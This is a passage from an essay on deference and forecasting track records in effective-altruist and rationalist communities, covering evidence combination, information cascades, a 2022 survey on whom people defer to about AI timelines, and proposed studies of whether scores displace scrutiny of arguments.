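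Assuming that everyone is repeating the same evidence can be just as wrong. Two people might both start with odds of 1 to 6 and then study entirely separate evidence. One ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, and the other at 1 to 2, or 33%. Averaging their estimates gives 50%. But the first person's evidence multiplied the odds by 12 and the second's by 3, so together they multiply the odds by 36, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. The first person should become *more* confident on hearing the lower estimate. Neither the percentages nor the two people's Brier scores show whether to average the estimates or combine the evidence, so somebody has to ask what each estimate was based on.

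A group can also go wrong when everyone in it reasons correctly. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a claim is true, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone who speaks later faces the same choice, so two people have settled the matter for the whole group. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

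0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

and it stays there whether a hundred people join or a million. If 25 people instead wrote down what their own evidence suggested before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Scores could stop such a cascade or start one. If the first two speakers have bad records, the third has a reason not to follow them. But if everyone can see who has the best score, they may all move towards that person's opinion, as happened in Huang's model of scientists tossing coins. One forum user who simulated several kinds of deference found that people usually become more accurate by deferring to the crowd, but can make it harder for the group to find the truth if others can't tell which of their opinions rest on their own evidence and which are borrowed.

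People can prevent some double counting by naming their sources, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends. If someone says that a drug causes brain bleeds and names the study they relied on, an expert may be able to reply that the researchers botched the analysis. Without the source, the expert has no specific evidence to assess. Sam Clarke, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), suggests that people who estimate when advanced AI will arrive name whoever they defer to instead of saying only "median 2040". Clarke suspects that discussions of the probability of doom would benefit from the same openness.

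A participant in the discussion of *Broad timelines* takes a different precaution. To avoid contributing to a cascade, they give probabilities somewhat closer to their own view than to the one they hold after deferring. Deferring gives them a later median date but also a higher chance that AI arrives very soon. They admit that the two views are hard to separate, because even their own view comes partly from talking to many people.

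### Whom people say they defer to

The most direct evidence is an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports whom they said they deferred to most, second most and third most on when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone below them. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices hardly changed the results.

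Metaculus, which keeps public scores, ranked below all of these people. One reader of the results had expected it to rank higher and more respondents to rely on surveys of AI researchers. If scores had been replacing scrutiny of arguments in this community by 2022, Metaculus should have ranked near the top. Respondents seem to have preferred individuals known for what they had written.

Clarke and McCaffary grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions, and they put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in the same group. Someone who spread their trust across those three may therefore have counted much of the same reasoning three times.

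The survey can't show why people chose these names, because it had no question about their reasons. A respondent might have named Cotra after going through her published model line by line, or because their friends trusted her. "Myself" may also be a flattering answer, and one reader suggested retitling the results "Who do people *claim* to defer to?" The respondents were also volunteers.

In the discussion of Clarke's 2022 post, a commenter argued that someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI in a certain year may think the reasons persuaded them, when they only used the reasons as an excuse to defer to the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this many times. If this is common, people were checking arguments less than they seemed to even before anyone brought up track records, so there is less scrutiny for scores to displace.

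Garfinkel saw further evidence of deference in the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which contained no substantial new arguments (a later post did). Garfinkel couldn't imagine the post having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it, and concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs were influencing people independently of his arguments.

That seems likely, but the stir doesn't show how much beliefs changed. The post's bleak tone may have upset people who didn't change their estimates. Others already knew Yudkowsky's arguments and may have learned only that he now drew a darker conclusion from them. And if Garfinkel is right, fame displaced scrutiny in this episode, since the people who deferred had no scored record to go on.

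One commenter in another forum discussion suspected that effective altruists were no more deferential, on average, than the graduate students, law students and education programme volunteers the commenter had also spent time with. The commenter thought effective altruists were just more likely to say when they were deferring, whereas people elsewhere would say "I think X" and might not know why they thought it.

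Critics replied that the community should be judged by the standards it sets itself. It often deals with moral philosophy and the distant future, where experts may have little advantage over a capable student, so its members have less reason to defer than most people. Saying openly that one is deferring may also impress outsiders without making anyone more accurate. Another participant thought effective altruists still deferred too little, because nearly everyone gives their own beliefs too much weight. This participant also thought that people who criticize the community's long-standing practices should more often consider that its members may have already thought about the objection.

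But people can overestimate how much thinking others have done. One person who works on biosecurity had spent dozens of hours, not hundreds, on basic questions such as whether the field should have its own community of effective altruists. They had reached only working hypotheses, and suspected the same was true in many other areas, even among the people who set priorities. Those who defer to such hypotheses may believe that someone has already checked them.

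At least one forum user has clearly described weighing up forecasters instead of examining their reasons. The user was trying to decide when to expect advanced AI, and reasoned that people such as Kokotajlo and Cotra were cleverer, better informed and thousands of hours ahead. The user then tried to work out which traits make a forecaster reliable, but assumed that the experts had already allowed for those too. Half jokingly, the user considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever one came up. They eventually decided that thinking about whom to trust had felt rigorous and humble but had let them avoid forming a view. They resolved to study the subject itself and to keep deferring, but with more thought.

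### If nobody kept score

Readers who ignored track records would still have to choose whom to read. *Dangers of deference* warns that the problems of deference get worse when people defer to someone because others already do. In a simple model, two equally good experts start with one follower each, and every newcomer picks an expert with a probability equal to that expert's share of the followers. In the long run, an expert is as likely to end up with 5% of the followers as with 50% or 95%, and there is a one in five chance that early luck alone will give one of them more than 90%.

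Confident writing can have a similar effect. In the discussion of *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai asked why so many people had missed strategic mistakes by Yudkowsky that had seemed obvious to Wei Dai at the time. One suggestion was a halo effect, and another was that Yudkowsky wrote too confidently. Wei Dai also thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a strategic problem but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had deferred to him on the second because of the first. A record that kept the two apart might have helped them. (Benson-Tilsen still considered Yudkowsky the best strategist available, and strategic choices are much harder to score than forecasts.)

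Praise for famous people's track records also spreads on its own. Garfinkel kept hearing that Yudkowsky's was exceptionally good, and wrote the post partly because newcomers seemed to know about his successes but not his failures. Another commenter claimed that from about 2004 to 2014 nobody in the world was better to defer to on AI risk than Yudkowsky. A rule against discussing credibility would have to cover such praise too, or readers would hear only the favorable part of the record.

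Some of the debate that scoring might displace has little value anyway. *Tools for deferring gracefully* describes a norm that anyone who makes a claim must defend it in debate or drop it. People who believe the claim on trust can't defend it properly, so they are tempted to invent reasons. Benson-Tilsen often sees this when people object to genetically engineering embryos. They raise a concern, concede that it doesn't hold up, stay just as uneasy, and look for another. Benson-Tilsen suspects that many of them object mainly because other people do. If so, rebutting their stated reasons wastes everyone's time.

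Such people could instead admit that they are deferring and say what would make them stop trusting the person they rely on. Benson-Tilsen would need to do a lot of work to follow a genetic argument about whether covid leaked from a laboratory, but would reconsider on learning that the trusted expert had fake credentials or had often made plausible arguments that proved wrong. People in this position may be able to scrutinize only the expert's record.

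A good track record can lead to more scrutiny of a person's arguments. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested that when researchers trust someone who is surprisingly confident, they should look into whatever that person looked into and judge it for themselves. Researchers would then use track records to choose which arguments to check first.

### How to measure displacement

Researchers could start by counting the comments on AI risk that discuss people and those that discuss arguments, before and after an event such as the release of the 2022 tournament's scores. They would need the totals as well as Garfinkel's ratio. Suppose a forum has 100 comments on arguments and 10 on people each week. If comments on people rise to 40, the ratio is well above a fifth, even though there are as many comments on arguments as before. If instead comments on arguments fall to 60, the ratio stays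 below a fifth despite the loss of 40 comments on arguments.

Researchers could run a new version of the 2022 survey that asks respondents why they defer to the people they name, and has them write down those people's main argument and its weakest step. Asking again a year later would show which respondents had changed their dates after the person they trusted did, and whether they could explain why.

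Only an experiment could separate the effect of scores from the effect of fame. Researchers could take a long argument about AI, plant a serious error in it, and randomly assign readers to three groups. One group would see no author, another a famous name, and the last an unknown name with an excellent forecasting score. If 40% of the first group found the error but only 30% of the last did, the score would have reduced successful checking by a quarter. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 360 readers per group. The comparison between the last two groups matters most for the dispute, because readers who don't see scores will usually see names.
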